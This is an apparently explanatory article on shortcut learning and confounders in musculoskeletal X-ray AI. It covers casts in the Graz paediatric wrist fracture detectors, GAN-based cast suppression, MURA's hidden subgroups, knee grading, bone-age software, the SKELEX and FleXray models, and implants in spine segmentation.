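A cast is also strong evidence of a fracture, since that is the main reason for wearing one. Figures from the Graz collection of children's wrist X-rays give an idea of how strong. *A generalizable large-scale foundation model for musculoskeletal radiographs* (2026) built a fracture-detection task from the collection's first-visit images, leaving out casts, uncertain diagnoses and views that did not show a known fracture. Of the remaining 9,924 images, 4,472 (45%) show a fracture. Subtracting both numbers from the collection's totals implies that at least 86% of the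 follow-up images show one, provided that the task and the collection use the same fracture labels. A network that could only tell follow-up from first-visit images would therefore predict fractures much better than chance.

### The Graz labels

The collection, GRAZPEDWRI-DX, covers 10,643 examinations of 6,091 patients, from infants to 19-year-olds. Over four years, radiologists, visiting colleagues and medical students drew 18,090 boxes around fractures, and paediatric radiologists checked the annotations. In 11% of the images, the annotators also outlined the new bone that forms on the surface of old bone as a fracture heals. Every image is tagged for whether it shows a cast and whether it comes from a first visit, so researchers can change the number of casts in a training set without relabelling any images.

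The boxes are less exact than the tags. Nagy and colleagues measured agreement between radiologists on 100 images using intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size score 0.5 when each covers two thirds of the other. The radiologists' boxes averaged 0.70, and a quarter of the comparisons were at or below 0.63.

### Four detectors with different exposure to casts

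Norris, Carrion and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing automated fracture detection in paediatric wrist X-rays*, used the cast tags to train four copies of YOLOv11 with different numbers of cast images. YOLOv11 is a network that draws a box around each suspected fracture and gives the box a confidence score. All four copies were trained on the same 10,162 cast-free images, plus 4,045, 2,022, 1,011 or no images with casts. The test set contained 3,043 images from 916 other patients, and 886 of those images showed a cast.

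The main measure was mean average precision. A predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union with a radiologist's box is at least 0.5. The evaluation software ranks the predicted boxes from all the test images by confidence. At each point down the list, it calculates precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of all fractures found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

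Suppose the test images contain three fractures and the detector draws four boxes, and the first, second and fourth in the ranking are correct. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first fracture, 1 at the second and 0.75 at the third, so in the simplest version of the calculation the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or 0.92. The "mean" refers to averaging over different kinds of object, so mean average precision equals average precision if fractures are the only kind.

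Norris and colleagues ran the test on the original images and again after two programs, CycleGAN and Pix2Pix, had erased the casts from the 886 images that showed them.

| Cast images in training | All training images | Original test images | Casts erased by CycleGAN | Casts erased by Pix2Pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,045 | 14,207 | 0.941 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| 2,022 | 12,184 | 0.936 | 0.899 | 0.919 |
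| 1,011 | 11,173 | 0.922 | 0.895 | 0.909 |
| 0 | 10,162 | 0.823 | 0.859 | 0.858 |

Leaving out every cast image cost 0.118. Putting a quarter of them back recovered 0.099, or 84% of the loss. For the detector that had never seen a cast, erasing the casts recovered at most 0.036, or 31%, and it made the other three detectors worse. (The abstract credits the 0.859 to Pix2Pix, but the results table gives it to CycleGAN. The two programs did not differ significantly there.)

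A stricter version of the score averages over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. By that measure, training with a quarter of the cast images recovered 79% of the loss, and the better suppression program recovered 18%. The higher thresholds require closer agreement than the Graz radiologists usually reached with one another, so the single-threshold score is probably the better guide to whether a detector finds fractures.

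### Whether the casts explain the gain

The total number of training images is unlikely to explain the gains, although networks generally improve with more data and the detectors with more cast images also had more images in total. The first 1,011 cast images added 0.099, the next 1,011 added 0.014, and the final 2,023 added 0.005. Growing a training set from 10,162 images to 11,173 would not normally produce a gain as large as the first.

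For comparison, Scherkl and colleagues enlarged a training set from the same collection with cast-free images. They trained YOLOv8, an older detector, in five sizes and tested it on 500 first-visit images. The five versions averaged 0.915 on the same measure when trained on 10,359 first-visit images, and adding 3,692 cast-free follow-up images raised that average by only 0.003. A fairer control would replace the cast images in Norris and colleagues' training sets with an equal number of cast-free ones, but those sets already contained every cast-free image available for training.

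Norris and colleagues trained only one detector for each mixture. They estimated the spread of the scores by resampling the test images 20 times, which does not show how much a second training run would differ. Scherkl and colleagues' five versions scored between 0.911 and 0.917 when trained on the same data, so the 0.005 difference between the two detectors with the most casts could easily be due to chance, but the drop to 0.823 is much too large for that.

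The scores also combine images with and without casts, so they probably understate how badly the unexposed detector did on images with casts. If the whole loss of 0.118 came from the 29% of test images that show a cast, and the score were a simple average over images, the loss on those images would be about 0.41. Weighting by fractures instead gives a loss closer to 0.3, because images with casts contain more fractures on average. Both figures are rough because average precision ranks the boxes from all the images together.

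All four detectors analyzed the same 886 cast images, so bone hidden by the plaster can't explain why one did so much worse than the others. The most likely reason is that its training hadn't prepared it for casts, though some of the other three's advantage may have come from using the cast itself as a sign of a fracture.

### How software erases a cast

CycleGAN and Pix2Pix are both generative adversarial networks. In these systems, one network (the generator) alters an image, and another (the discriminator) estimates whether an image is real or came from the generator. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them. *GAN-based bone suppression using a combined loss function* describes a similar system for removing bones from X-rays, and some developers suppress metal in spine images.

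Hospitals do not have pairs of images showing the same wrist at the same moment with and without a cast, which would be the ideal training material. CycleGAN instead uses two unrelated sets of images, one with casts and one without. It trains two generators, *G*, which removes casts, and *F*, which adds them. For an image *x* that shows a cast, training works as follows.

1. *G* produces *G*(*x*), a version of the image without the cast.
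2. A discriminator estimates whether *G*(*x*) is a real cast-free image. The loss for *G* rises when the discriminator recognises it as generated.
3. *F* puts a cast back on, which gives *F*(*G*(*x*)). The loss rises with the difference between this image and the original, |*F*(*G*(*x*)) − *x*|.
4. *G* also receives a real cast-free image, and the loss rises if it changes anything.

Training applies the same steps in reverse to images without casts. The penalty in step 3 is meant to stop *G* from replacing the patient's wrist with some other realistic wrist.

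None of these steps compares *G*(*x*) with the bone under the cast, because there is no image of it. Step 2 favours images that look like typical cast-free wrists. Those wrists are less often broken, so *G* might smooth over a faint fracture line to match them. It might also turn an ambiguous shadow into a line that isn't in the bone. Step 3 gives some protection, since *F* has to restore the original picture, including any fracture. But *F* may be able to do that from traces in *G*(*x*) that are too faint for a doctor or a fracture detector to use.

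Pix2Pix must be trained on paired images, in this case the same X-ray with and without a cast. To make the pairs, Norris and colleagues used a classifier to find the 10,000 images least likely to show a cast among 31,001 wrist X-rays from a hospital in Melbourne, then used a CycleGAN to add an artificial cast to each one. They trained Pix2Pix on 8,000 of these pairs, with the artificial-cast image as input and the original as the correct output. Pix2Pix's loss can therefore penalise errors in the bone itself, which CycleGAN's cannot.

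On the other 2,000 pairs, the best Pix2Pix model's output had a median structural similarity of 0.957 to the untouched images, where 1 means identical, so it could remove casts drawn by CycleGAN. Real casts are harder to remove, because plaster absorbs part of the beam and an artificial cast may leave more of the bone detail intact. In Norris and colleagues' examples from Graz, Pix2Pix left more of the cast visible than CycleGAN did but kept the bone sharper. CycleGAN blurred both the outer edge of the bone and the fine mesh inside it.

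This blurring may partly explain why suppression lowered the scores of the three detectors trained on casts. Norris and colleagues also suggest that those detectors had adapted to real casts, so a partly erased cast differed more from their training images than an intact one did. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations because they erased casts only from the test images. A detector trained on images with erased casts might do better.

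### Earlier studies of cast suppression

The method dates from 2021, when Hržić, Žužić and colleagues published *Cast suppression in radiographs by generative adversarial networks*. They used 9,672 X-rays of children's wrists, half with casts, and compared CycleGANs of different designs and image sizes on 718 images with casts. A version using images 512 pixels across did best.

The researchers had no cast-free image of the same wrist to compare against, so they had to judge the results indirectly. They compared histograms, which count how many pixels have each brightness level. Histograms don't record where the pixels are, so moving a fracture line to another part of the bone would leave the histogram unchanged. They also asked radiologists to rank the images by quality, but an image can look excellent and still show the bone incorrectly.

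In their 2024 study, Norris and colleagues tried to measure how useful X-rays altered by a CycleGAN are to doctors. They found 20 cases in which the original report had recommended a CT scan or another X-ray without the cast. Three radiologists then read each case again with the original and altered images side by side. The radiologists said the altered image had improved their confidence in 13, 16 and 11 of the 20 cases, respectively. Most of their reports matched the originals, and in three readings they reported a fracture that the original report had not mentioned.

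Follow-up imaging settled the diagnosis in 10 of the cases, and all but two of the radiologists' reports agreed with it. In one, a radiologist described a fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone at the base of the thumb, but the bone was normal according to the CT report. In the other, a radiologist thought a dark line might be a fracture of the radius, but the two other radiologists saw no fracture and there was none in the follow-up report. Either finding could have come from the software or from an ordinary misreading. No group of radiologists read only the original images under the same conditions, so the study can't show which it was, or whether better images caused the extra confidence.

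The same radiologists also viewed a mixture of real and generated images and judged 62% of the generated ones to be real. Norris and colleagues treat this as a sign of quality. It also means a doctor would often be unable to tell when the software had invented something, so a hospital using the tool would need to keep the original image beside the altered one.

Lee and colleagues reported in 2025 that erasing splints with a CycleGAN improved automated fracture detection in adults, which seems to conflict with the 2026 experiment. Norris and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Lee's detector was trained on FracAtlas, which covers several parts of the body and has no labels for splints or casts, so the training images may have included few or no wrists in splints. Lee's detector would then resemble the one trained without casts, the only one of the four that suppression helped.

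### Whether a detector uses the cast as a shortcut

Networks learn to recognise casts easily. In *AI-based detection and classification of distal radius fractures using low-effort data labeling*, Tobler, Cyriac and colleagues (2021) trained networks on wrist X-rays from the University Hospital Basel. Their best models had an AUROC of 1.00 for casts and 0.99 for metal. When trained on only 500 to 2,000 images, the cast models scored 0.99 or higher, while the fracture models for frontal views scored between 0.82 and 0.96. If a cast predicts the label, a network can therefore learn to use it from fewer examples than it needs to recognise a fracture.

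Tobler and colleagues used keywords in the radiology reports to choose and label the training images, which saved labour. Images in the "cast" class came from any department if the report contained the word "cast". Those in the "no cast" class came only from the emergency department, after the researchers had removed every report that mentioned a cast, a plate, surgical fixation or a follow-up. As a result, the "cast" class also contained many healing bones, and the two classes may have differed in the X-ray machines used or the position of the arm. Any of these differences could be a confounder. The test images were selected the same way, so a high score on them can't rule out confounding.

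The perfect score probably reflects the casts themselves, because casts are easy to see. The classifier that Norris and colleagues used to sort their Melbourne images supports this. It was 99.5% accurate on Graz images that people had tagged by eye. The selection method would be more harmful in a fracture dataset. A developer who collected fractures from every department and healthy wrists only from emergency reports without the word "cast" would put almost every cast in the fracture class. Tobler and colleagues avoided this by taking both classes for their fracture models from the emergency department, so their AUROC of 0.98 for fractures does not apply to wrists in casts.

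The detectors in the 2026 experiment had a harder task than a classifier that gives the whole image one score and can lower its loss by responding to the cast alone. A detector also has to draw a box that overlaps the radiologist's, and a cast around the whole forearm gives little indication of where the bone is broken.

This limits the shortcut but does not remove it. Many wrist fractures are near the end of the radius, so a box drawn there will sometimes overlap a fracture well enough by luck. The detector can also raise its confidence in every box it draws on an image with a cast. Average precision is calculated by ranking the boxes from all images together, so this would improve the overall score as long as fractures are more common under casts. It would also cause false alarms on healed wrists still in a cast. Norris and colleagues did not test for this, and they report no separate results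 for images with and without casts in their main text.

Heat maps of other detectors trained on the Graz images suggest that training a network with boxes drawn around fractures does not make it rely only on the fracture. Till, Tschauner and colleagues (2023), in *Development and optimization of AI algorithms for wrist fracture detection in children*, mapped which areas of the image influenced the output of different versions of YOLOv7. The more accurate versions used broader areas than the less accurate ones, which concentrated on the area around the fracture. The broader areas could include a cast, but they also include the rest of the bone, which is reasonable for a detector to use. Till and colleagues did not analyse casts separately.

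*Detecting Distal Radius Fractures Using a Segmentation-Based Deep Learning Model* describes a network trained on fractures outlined pixel by pixel. Its AUROC was 0.97 on 386 emergency examinations and 0.95 on those without a cast. Casts could have made some fractures easier to identify, as drains did for collapsed lungs, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

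Scherkl and colleagues found that follow-up images made no significant difference to their ordinary classifiers, which had no boxes to keep them from relying on casts. This is somewhat reassuring, because classifiers that depended on casts would probably have missed more fractures in first-visit images, where there is no cast. Adding the follow-up images with casts raised the YOLOv8 detectors' average precision on first-visit images from 0.915 to 0.923. However, Scherkl and colleagues describe setting aside test data by image rather than by patient, so some of the added images may have shown the same fractures as the test images. This would make follow-up images look more useful than they are. The test set also contained only first-visit images, so it can't reveal false alarms on casts.

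The Graz collection could support a direct test, with images sorted by fracture and cast as Kina and Petersen sorted chest X-rays by disease and drain. By the same subtraction as before, the collection contains between about 400 and 1,300 follow-up images without a visible fracture. Some of those will show casts, and a model that uses casts as a shortcut for detecting fractures would raise false alarms on them.

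### What a developer should do with cast images

If a detector will receive X-rays of wrists in casts, the developer should include some in its training. In the 2026 experiment, about 1,000 were enough to recover most of the loss, which limits the expert time needed for labelling. Suppression is mainly useful for a detector that wasn't trained on casts and that the user can't retrain, as may be true of a commercial product. Even then, the hospital should test it first, because the same software would worsen the performance of a detector already trained on casts.

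A detector used only on first-visit images has less need for training images with casts, and Scherkl and colleagues advise developers to weigh the small benefit of including them against the work of labelling them. On follow-up images, doctors mainly want to see whether the bone has shifted and how well it is healing, and the 2026 experiment did not measure either.

Developers who lack X-rays with casts could add artificial casts to existing images. Hržić (2022) notes in a doctoral thesis, *Machine learning models for detection of targeted features*, that the network for removing casts can also add realistic ones, and suggests using them to make other models more robust. Norris and colleagues propose adding casts to images that already have fracture labels, which would save annotating new ones. Developers could add casts to healthy and broken wrists in equal proportion, so that a cast would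 no longer predict a fracture in those images. Neither Hržić nor Norris and colleagues have tested whether a detector trained on artificial casts works on real ones.

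## Fractures, metalwork and joint wear in one bone X-ray dataset

Developers trained the chest and wrist models to find one condition each. MURA, a public Stanford collection of about 40,000 X-rays of the arm from shoulder to fingers, labels images only as "normal" or "abnormal", and about 41% are abnormal. The abnormal label covers fractures, tumours and worn joints, as well as plates and screws from earlier operations.

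A plate makes an X-ray abnormal, so a model that responds to it gives the right answer. Metal is therefore not a shortcut here in the way that a chest drain was. But a plate is much easier to see than early joint wear, and a single score for "abnormal" does not separate the two.

### What the single label concealed

In the same 2019 study as their audit of chest drains, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues separated fractures, metal hardware and degenerative joint disease (wear) in MURA cases. A radiologist had reviewed a set of these cases and recorded which showed each finding. The researchers trained a DenseNet on 13,942 cases with the original labels and tested it on 714 others.

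| Finding | Share of abnormal cases | Share that the original labels caught |
|---|---|---|
| Degenerative disease | 43% | 60% |
| Fracture | 30% | 92% |
| Hardware | 11% | 85% |

The AUROC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for cases with hardware and 0.76 for cases with degenerative disease. An AUROC of 0.76 means the model gave a healthy joint a higher score than a worn one in about a quarter of pairs.

As with the chest drains, the overall AUROC is a weighted average of the subgroup values, so easy cases with metal raise it. These cases make up only 11% of the abnormal cases in MURA, so they raise the overall AUROC by about 0.01. The effect would be larger in an orthopaedic clinic that sees many patients after surgery. If half of the clinic's abnormal images showed metal and the other half showed wear, the same model would score a respectable 0.87 despite being poor at detecting wear.

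The published figures are slightly inconsistent. If wear made up 43% of the abnormal cases and had an AUROC of 0.76, the overall score could not exceed 0.90 even if the model ranked everything else perfectly. The reported 0.91 suggests that wear carried less weight in the overall score than in the radiologist's review, probably because the overall score used the original labels, which class many worn joints as normal.

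Those missing labels also affect training. If a model recognises wear perfectly but can't tell which worn joints somebody labelled, its loss is lowest when it scores every worn joint 0.60, compared with 0.85 for hardware and 0.92 for fractures. At a threshold of 0.7, it would flag the hardware and the fractures but none of the joints that showed only wear.

These lower scores would not necessarily reduce the AUROC, because a worn joint scored 0.60 still ranks above a healthy one scored 0.05. But the omissions were probably not random. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave minor findings out of their reports. If so, the labels mostly missed mild wear, and training pushed the model to treat it as normal.

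Missing labels in a test set lower the AUROC even for a perfect model. If a test set had 100 healthy joints and 100 worn ones, but only 60 of the worn joints were labelled "abnormal", a model that scored every worn joint above every healthy one would have an AUROC of about 0.86. The 40 unlabelled worn joints would count as normal, and the labelled ones would score higher than them only half the time.

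Joint wear is also harder to see than a screw, and the study can't show how much the labels and the difficulty of the task each contribute to the low score. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that the gap would matter clinically, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected. That is reasonable for an emergency department, but less so for a clinic looking for early arthritis.

The researchers also tried to find weak subgroups automatically. They used software to group the test images by the model's internal features, then compared a group with many errors with a group with few. This worked for pneumothorax, where 84% of the low-error group had a chest drain, compared with 17% of the high-error group. In MURA, the two groups had similar shares of images with hardware (26% and 29%) and joint wear (8% and 12%), so the method would not have exposed the problem without a radiologist's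 labels.

### What a grading scale does with other diseases

Many AI models for bone X-rays grade one disease rather than detect abnormalities in general. Doctors usually grade knee osteoarthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, from 0 (no osteoarthritis) to 4 (severe), based on bony spurs, narrowing of the joint space and changes in the bone. The scale has no grade for a fracture, a tumour or an artificial knee.

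A typical classifier calculates a raw score *z* for each grade and turns the five scores into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / [exp(*z*₀) + exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + exp(*z*₃) + exp(*z*₄)]

The model always has to divide a total probability of 1 among the five grades. If a knee with a tumour and no wear gets a raw score of 4 for grade 0 and 0 for each of the others, the model gives grade 0 a probability of 93%. This is correct about wear, but a doctor in a hurry could take it to mean that the knee is healthy.

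Some models instead have a separate output for each threshold on the scale, such as "at least grade 2". These have the same limitation, because a knee that meets none of the thresholds receives grade 0.

Other conditions would produce different mistakes. Rheumatoid arthritis, an inflammatory disease, also narrows the joint space, so a model may grade it as osteoarthritis, which is treated differently. An artificial knee has no natural joint surfaces to assess, so a model could give it any grade. The LumbarDISC spine dataset has a similar gap because it excludes hardware and active non-degenerative disease. An infected disc can lose height much as a worn one does, but a model trained on LumbarDISC has no examples from which to learn the difference.

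Tests of bone-age software show what can happen when a model cannot reject an image. Bone age is an estimate of a child's skeletal maturity from a hand X-ray. The review *AI in Musculoskeletal Imaging* counts it among the most established uses of AI in this field. In *Can AI distinguish a bone radiograph from photos of flowers or cars?*, Yi, Arun and colleagues (2021) tested a free web program that had won an international competition in 2017 with an average error of about four months. They gave it 50 children's hand X-rays and 350 unsuitable images: 50 each of elbows, adult chests, street numbers, faces, flowers, cars and houses.

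The program returned a bone age for every image and never gave a warning. Some of the answers would have looked plausible in a report. For elbow X-rays of children with an average age of 10.3 years, the mean estimate was 5.2 years. In another test, on chest X-rays of children aged one to five, the mean estimate was 11.2 years, and 49 of the 50 estimates were above five.

This test shows that the program had no check that would stop it if it were wrong about an X-ray of a hand with a surgical wire. It does not show that the program would be wrong, because a photograph of a flower differs from a normal hand X-ray much more than an X-ray showing a wire does. Yi and colleagues tested only one program and note that a paid version may have such a check.

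More realistic images can also cause errors. AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022) describes how University of Maryland researchers tested a bone age model on hand X-rays altered to imitate variations seen in ordinary practice. The model had generalised well to images from elsewhere, but some of its errors on the altered images were large enough to matter clinically.

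BoneXpert, a widely used bone-age program, validates its own input and rejects 0.4% of images, according to *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination*. The paper treats self-validation as a requirement for any system that works without supervision. For *Validation of a deep learning algorithm for bone age estimation among patients*, a team in São Paulo instead filtered images by hand, removing X-rays with catheters or with deformities that hindered the analysis.

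Metal would be the easiest thing to screen out for a knee grader, since networks detect it almost perfectly. A screen for tumours, infections and inflammatory arthritis would be much harder to build, because it would need to recognise the diseases that the grader's developers left out.

### Research knees and routine knees

Developers often train knee-grading models on the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study that followed people with or at risk of osteoarthritis. Central readers graded its X-rays, so the labels are more consistent than those from routine reports. In *KneeFS-Net*, Alam, Mahi and colleagues (2026) trained a small grading model on this collection and tested it on two sets of X-rays from Bangladesh, one from a single hospital and the other from a teleradiology company that reads images sent in by 219 centres.

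They measured agreement with the reference grades by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It is calculated as

κ = 1 − Σ(*i* − *j*)²*O*ᵢⱼ / Σ(*i* − *j*)²*E*ᵢⱼ

where *O*ᵢⱼ is the number of knees with reference grade *i* and predicted grade *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. An error of two grades counts four times as much as an error of one.

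| Test images | Knees | Kappa | Wrong by more than one grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osteoarthritis Initiative | 826 | 0.863 | 23 |
| Bangladeshi hospital | 271 | 0.803 | 5 |
| Teleradiology, before adaptation | 1,000 | 0.656 | 51 |
| Teleradiology, after adaptation | 1,000 | 0.823 | 3 |

The hospital's images resembled the research images, and the model's agreement fell only slightly on them. Most of the teleradiology images were grainier, varied more in scale and often contained artefacts. Alam and colleagues think image quality explains the larger drop in agreement on these images, although they did not test this directly. The patients also differed in age, averaging 43 years in the teleradiology archive and 64 in the research collection.

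To adapt the model, the researchers first trained it on 6,092 ungraded knees from the teleradiology archive. They then trained it on the research knees and some of the 1,000 local knees that radiologists had graded, and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups until each local knee had been used for testing. Adding only the ungraded images raised kappa from 0.656 to 0.738, adding only the local grades raised it to 0.783, and adding both raised it to 0.823. Even with both, the model's agreement with individual radiologists was lower than their agreement with one another (0.764 compared with 0.869).

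The model's score of 0.656 comes from filtered images. Alam and colleagues had removed artificial knees, other surgically treated knees and poor-quality images from both Bangladeshi sets. At the hospital, 479 X-rays yielded 271 usable knees. Experts also checked the joint regions the software had located, and the researchers excluded those that failed the check. Implants therefore cannot explain the drop in agreement, which occurred among knees that suited the scale.

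The researchers also could not have obtained an unfiltered kappa by putting the images of artificial knees back, because an artificial knee has no correct Kellgren–Lawrence grade to compare with the model's answer. A test on these patients would have to measure how often the software gives no grade.

### Separate labels for metalwork

For *Deep learning for accurately recognizing common causes of shoulder pain on radiographs*, Grauhan, Niehues and colleagues (2021) extracted 3,682 X-rays from the archives of several institutions and removed only the 38 that did not show a shoulder. The remaining images included some taken in emergency rooms and during operations. A radiologist labelled each one for fracture, dislocation, calcium deposits, osteoarthritis, metal used to fix a bone, and artificial joints. An image could have several labels or none.

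The dataset has labels for metalwork because it often occurs with fractures and could affect the model's accuracy. In the full collection, 27% of the images showed a fracture, 13% fixation metal and 13% an artificial joint. A model trained with only the label "abnormal" could have achieved much of its score by detecting the metal.

On 269 test images, the AUROC was 0.998 for fixation metal, 1.00 for artificial joints, 0.945 for osteoarthritis, 0.896 for dislocation, 0.871 for fracture and 0.800 for calcium deposits. The osteoarthritis result is far better than the 0.76 for wear in MURA. Purpose-made labels could plausibly explain the difference, but the two studies used different joints and test images, and two radiologists reading the shoulder test set agreed only moderately on which images showed osteoarthritis.

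The test set also differed from ordinary practice. Only seven of its 269 images had no finding, compared with 27% of the whole collection, so the fracture score mostly measures how well the model separates broken shoulders from shoulders with some other problem. Grauhan and colleagues chose one image per patient for the test set and used all the remaining X-rays for training and validation, so the model may have been trained on other images of the test patients.

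Labelling metal separately does not stop a model from using it as a shortcut for detecting fractures. Each finding has its own output, and the fracture output can still respond to plates. Grauhan and colleagues show a heat map of a broken upper arm with metalwork, in which the fracture output responded to the break and the metal output to the metal. This is encouraging, but it is only one image. Comparing the fracture AUROC in shoulders with and without metal would be a better test, and it would be easy to calculate from their labels.

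### SKELEX and training on a whole archive

More recent models first learn from far larger collections of images without diagnostic labels. *A generalizable large-scale foundation model for musculoskeletal radiographs* describes SKELEX, which researchers at Seoul National University released in February 2026. They pretrained it on 1,296,540 X-rays of 15 body parts, taken at the university's hospital from 2010 to 2016, and kept images from patients with injuries, tumours, infections, inflammatory disease and earlier surgery.

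Keyword counts from the radiology reports give a rough idea of the mix of cases in the dataset. "Postop" produced 127,765 matches, "splint" 7,398, terms for tumours 27,781, and terms for infections about 3,100. These are not patient counts, since one report can match several terms and may mention a disease only to rule it out.

During pretraining, the model learned to fill in a hidden 75% of each X-ray from the rest. This stage used no diagnoses, so the model couldn't learn that a plate predicts a fracture label. It can still learn this later, when developers train it on labelled images for a particular task.

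The developers then compared SKELEX with a vision transformer and a ResNet-101, both pretrained on ordinary photographs. The table shows AUROCs for six of the tasks.

| Task and dataset | SKELEX | Vision transformer | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality, MURA | 0.861 | 0.833 | 0.846 |
| Implant, Graz wrists | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Implant, FracAtlas | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.999 |
| Fracture, Graz wrists | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.986 |
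| Bone tumour, BTXRD | 0.954 | 0.902 | 0.903 |
| Malignant or benign tumour, BTXRD | 0.975 | 0.895 | 0.900 |

Pretraining SKELEX on hospital X-rays helped most with tumours. With a tenth of the labelled tumour data, it scored 0.903, about the same as the other networks with all of it. Pretraining made little difference for implants, which the other networks already detected well, and ResNet-101 was slightly better on wrist fractures. The tumour collection has no patient identifiers, so the developers split it by image, and some patients may appear in both the training and test sets.

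These results support pretraining on bone X-rays, but they provide little evidence on whether to filter them. The developers did not pretrain a second model on the same archive after removing images with implants, casts or tumours. A filtered archive of a million bone X-rays might have produced much of the same improvement.

The MURA result also leaves the 2019 question open, because the developers reported it by body part (0.854 for the upper arm, for example) but not separately for metal, fractures and wear. The 0.861 score is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.91, which came from a different test set.

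SKELEX can also mark unusual areas without further training. When its developers hid a whole tumour or fracture, the model filled the gap with normal-looking bone, so the difference between the reconstruction and the original could serve as a map of abnormalities. Printed text and metal from clothing would also have affected the maps, so in the tumour images the developers cropped to the bone around the tumour and compared it with normal bone from the same place. These maps have the same weakness as MURA's label because they don't identify the cause of an abnormality.

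A later version of the model names some of the causes. It has separate outputs for abnormality in general, type of tumour, location, type of fracture and presence of an implant. Its training data came from several collections, and none of the public ones had labels for everything. The developers therefore used a loss that skips unknown labels:

*L* = Σ(1 − *m*)ℓ(*p*, *y*)

Here ℓ is the usual loss for one label, *p* is the prediction, *y* is the recorded answer, and *m* is 1 if the label is unknown and 0 if it is known. A tumour image from a collection without fracture labels therefore does not train the fracture output, whereas a simpler program might have treated it as showing unbroken bone.

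In cross-validation, the AUROC was above 0.95 for tumours, fractures and implants. The developers also show MURA images that the model labelled as containing a fracture, tumour or implant, matching an orthopaedic surgeon's notes. These are selected examples, so they don't give an error rate.

The method would not have filled in MURA's missing labels for joint wear. It requires developers to know which labels are missing, and MURA labels an overlooked worn joint "normal", just like a healthy one. The new model also has no output for joint wear, the weakest of the subgroups reported in 2019.

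### FleXray and surgical hardware

Other broad models outline anatomy instead of diagnosing disease. *FleXray* (Butoi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, released that September, that outlines 60 structures, mostly bones, anywhere in the body. Outlining bones by hand on thousands of X-rays would take too long, so the team created most of the training images from CT scans. Their software simulates X-rays passing through a scan whose bones are already outlined, which produces a flat image and the matching outlines together.

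On eight collections of real X-rays not used in training, the average overlap with the correct outlines was 0.875 on a scale from 0 to 1. Networks trained specifically for each collection averaged 0.914. Butoi and colleagues do not report separate results for images with implants.

The paper shows six failures on other X-rays, including a forearm from MURA with a plate and screws. The other five include a finger at an oblique angle, an overexposed shoulder and the lower leg of a four-year-old, so metal is only one of the causes of failure. One example is too few to estimate how often the model fails on images with hardware.

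Butoi and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data. Their software didn't add implants or diseases to the simulated images, so the data contained only those already present in the original CT scans. They say this leads to failures on severe injuries and other unusual images, and they propose adding targeted examples of these, real or simulated.

The experiments support this idea for anatomy. The CT scans rarely included hands, and without real X-rays in the training data, the model's overlap score on a collection of wrist images was 0.004. Adding 535 real X-rays of hands, feet and arms, which made up only 4% of the training samples, raised the score to 0.946.

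The evidence on disease is weaker. During training, the software randomly changed the density of each organ, which made some lungs look unusually white. This made almost no difference to the model's outlines of healthy lungs, but it raised the overlap for lungs with pneumonia from 0.894 to 0.914. The number of pneumonia images with an overlap below 0.85 fell from 122 to 50.

The model can also learn a new target from fairly few examples. Butoi and colleagues retrained it on about 130 labelled X-rays to find bone tumours. Its average precision was 23%, compared with 7% for a standard network trained from scratch. Both figures are low, and every test image contained a tumour, so the experiment did not measure false alarms on healthy bones.

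None of these experiments added metal. Changing the density of existing organs would not imitate a plate well, because a plate has sharp edges and covers part of the bone. Developers could instead insert virtual plates and screws into the CT scans before simulating the X-rays. They would still know the exact bone outlines, even behind the metal, which is an advantage over using real X-rays of patients with implants. They would then need real X-rays showing implants to check whether the simulated metal had helped.

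## Metal implants in spine X-rays

Surgeons treat some damaged or unstable spines by fusing two or more vertebrae. They put screws into the bones, join the screws with rods, and often fit a spacer called a cage in place of a disc. Afterwards, they measure angles on side-view X-rays to check the shape of the spine. Software for this task outlines the vertebrae or marks their corners, then calculates the angles from lines through the corners. If metal distorts an outline, the measurement changes.

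The angle across L4 and L5, the two lowest vertebrae of the lower back, is measured between the top surface of L4 and the bottom surface of L5. On a vertebra 35 mm from front to back, moving one corner up by 2 mm tilts the line along that surface by about 3°, and moving it 6 mm tilts it by about 10°. Errors of that size can affect treatment. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Manual Measurement of Spinopelvic Sagittal Parameters* (Jiménez Méndez, Gallo Tafur and colleagues, 2026) cites a mismatch of more than 10° between the curve of the lower back and the shape of the pelvis as a threshold that surgeons use to plan corrections.

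Some developers have trained models on X-rays with implants, labeling the metal as a separate object. Others have trained models only on X-rays without implants, then erased the metal from each new X-ray before taking measurements.

### Labelling the metal

In *Convolutional Neural Networks based automated segmentation and labelling of the lumbar spine* (2020), Sándor Kónya and colleagues at a German hospital used 730 X-rays for training and 100 for testing. More than 70% of the training images showed implants, including screws, rods, bone cement and several types of cage.

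A screw inside a vertebra occupies the same pixels as the bone, which complicates labelling. The researchers compared two kinds of network that handle this overlap differently. Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel to a single class, so a pixel showing both screw and bone must be labelled as one or the other. Instance segmentation outlines each object separately, and the outlines can overlap.

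YOLACT, an instance network, scored highest, with a mean intersection over union of 91.6%. U-Net, the best semantic network, reached 88.6%, although it classified slightly more pixels correctly. Mask R-CNN, the other instance network, reached 86.8%, so allowing outlines to overlap did not guarantee a better score.

These scores don't show how well the networks separated metal from bone. Kónya and colleagues merged all the outlines in each image into one shape before scoring it, so that they could compare networks with different kinds of output. Labeling a screw as part of a vertebra therefore wouldn't have lowered a network's score. Merging also left only two classes, the shape and the background, so the mean probably includes the background, which is easy to label correctly. The researchers didn't report separate results for images with and without implants, or train a second model without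 the implant images.

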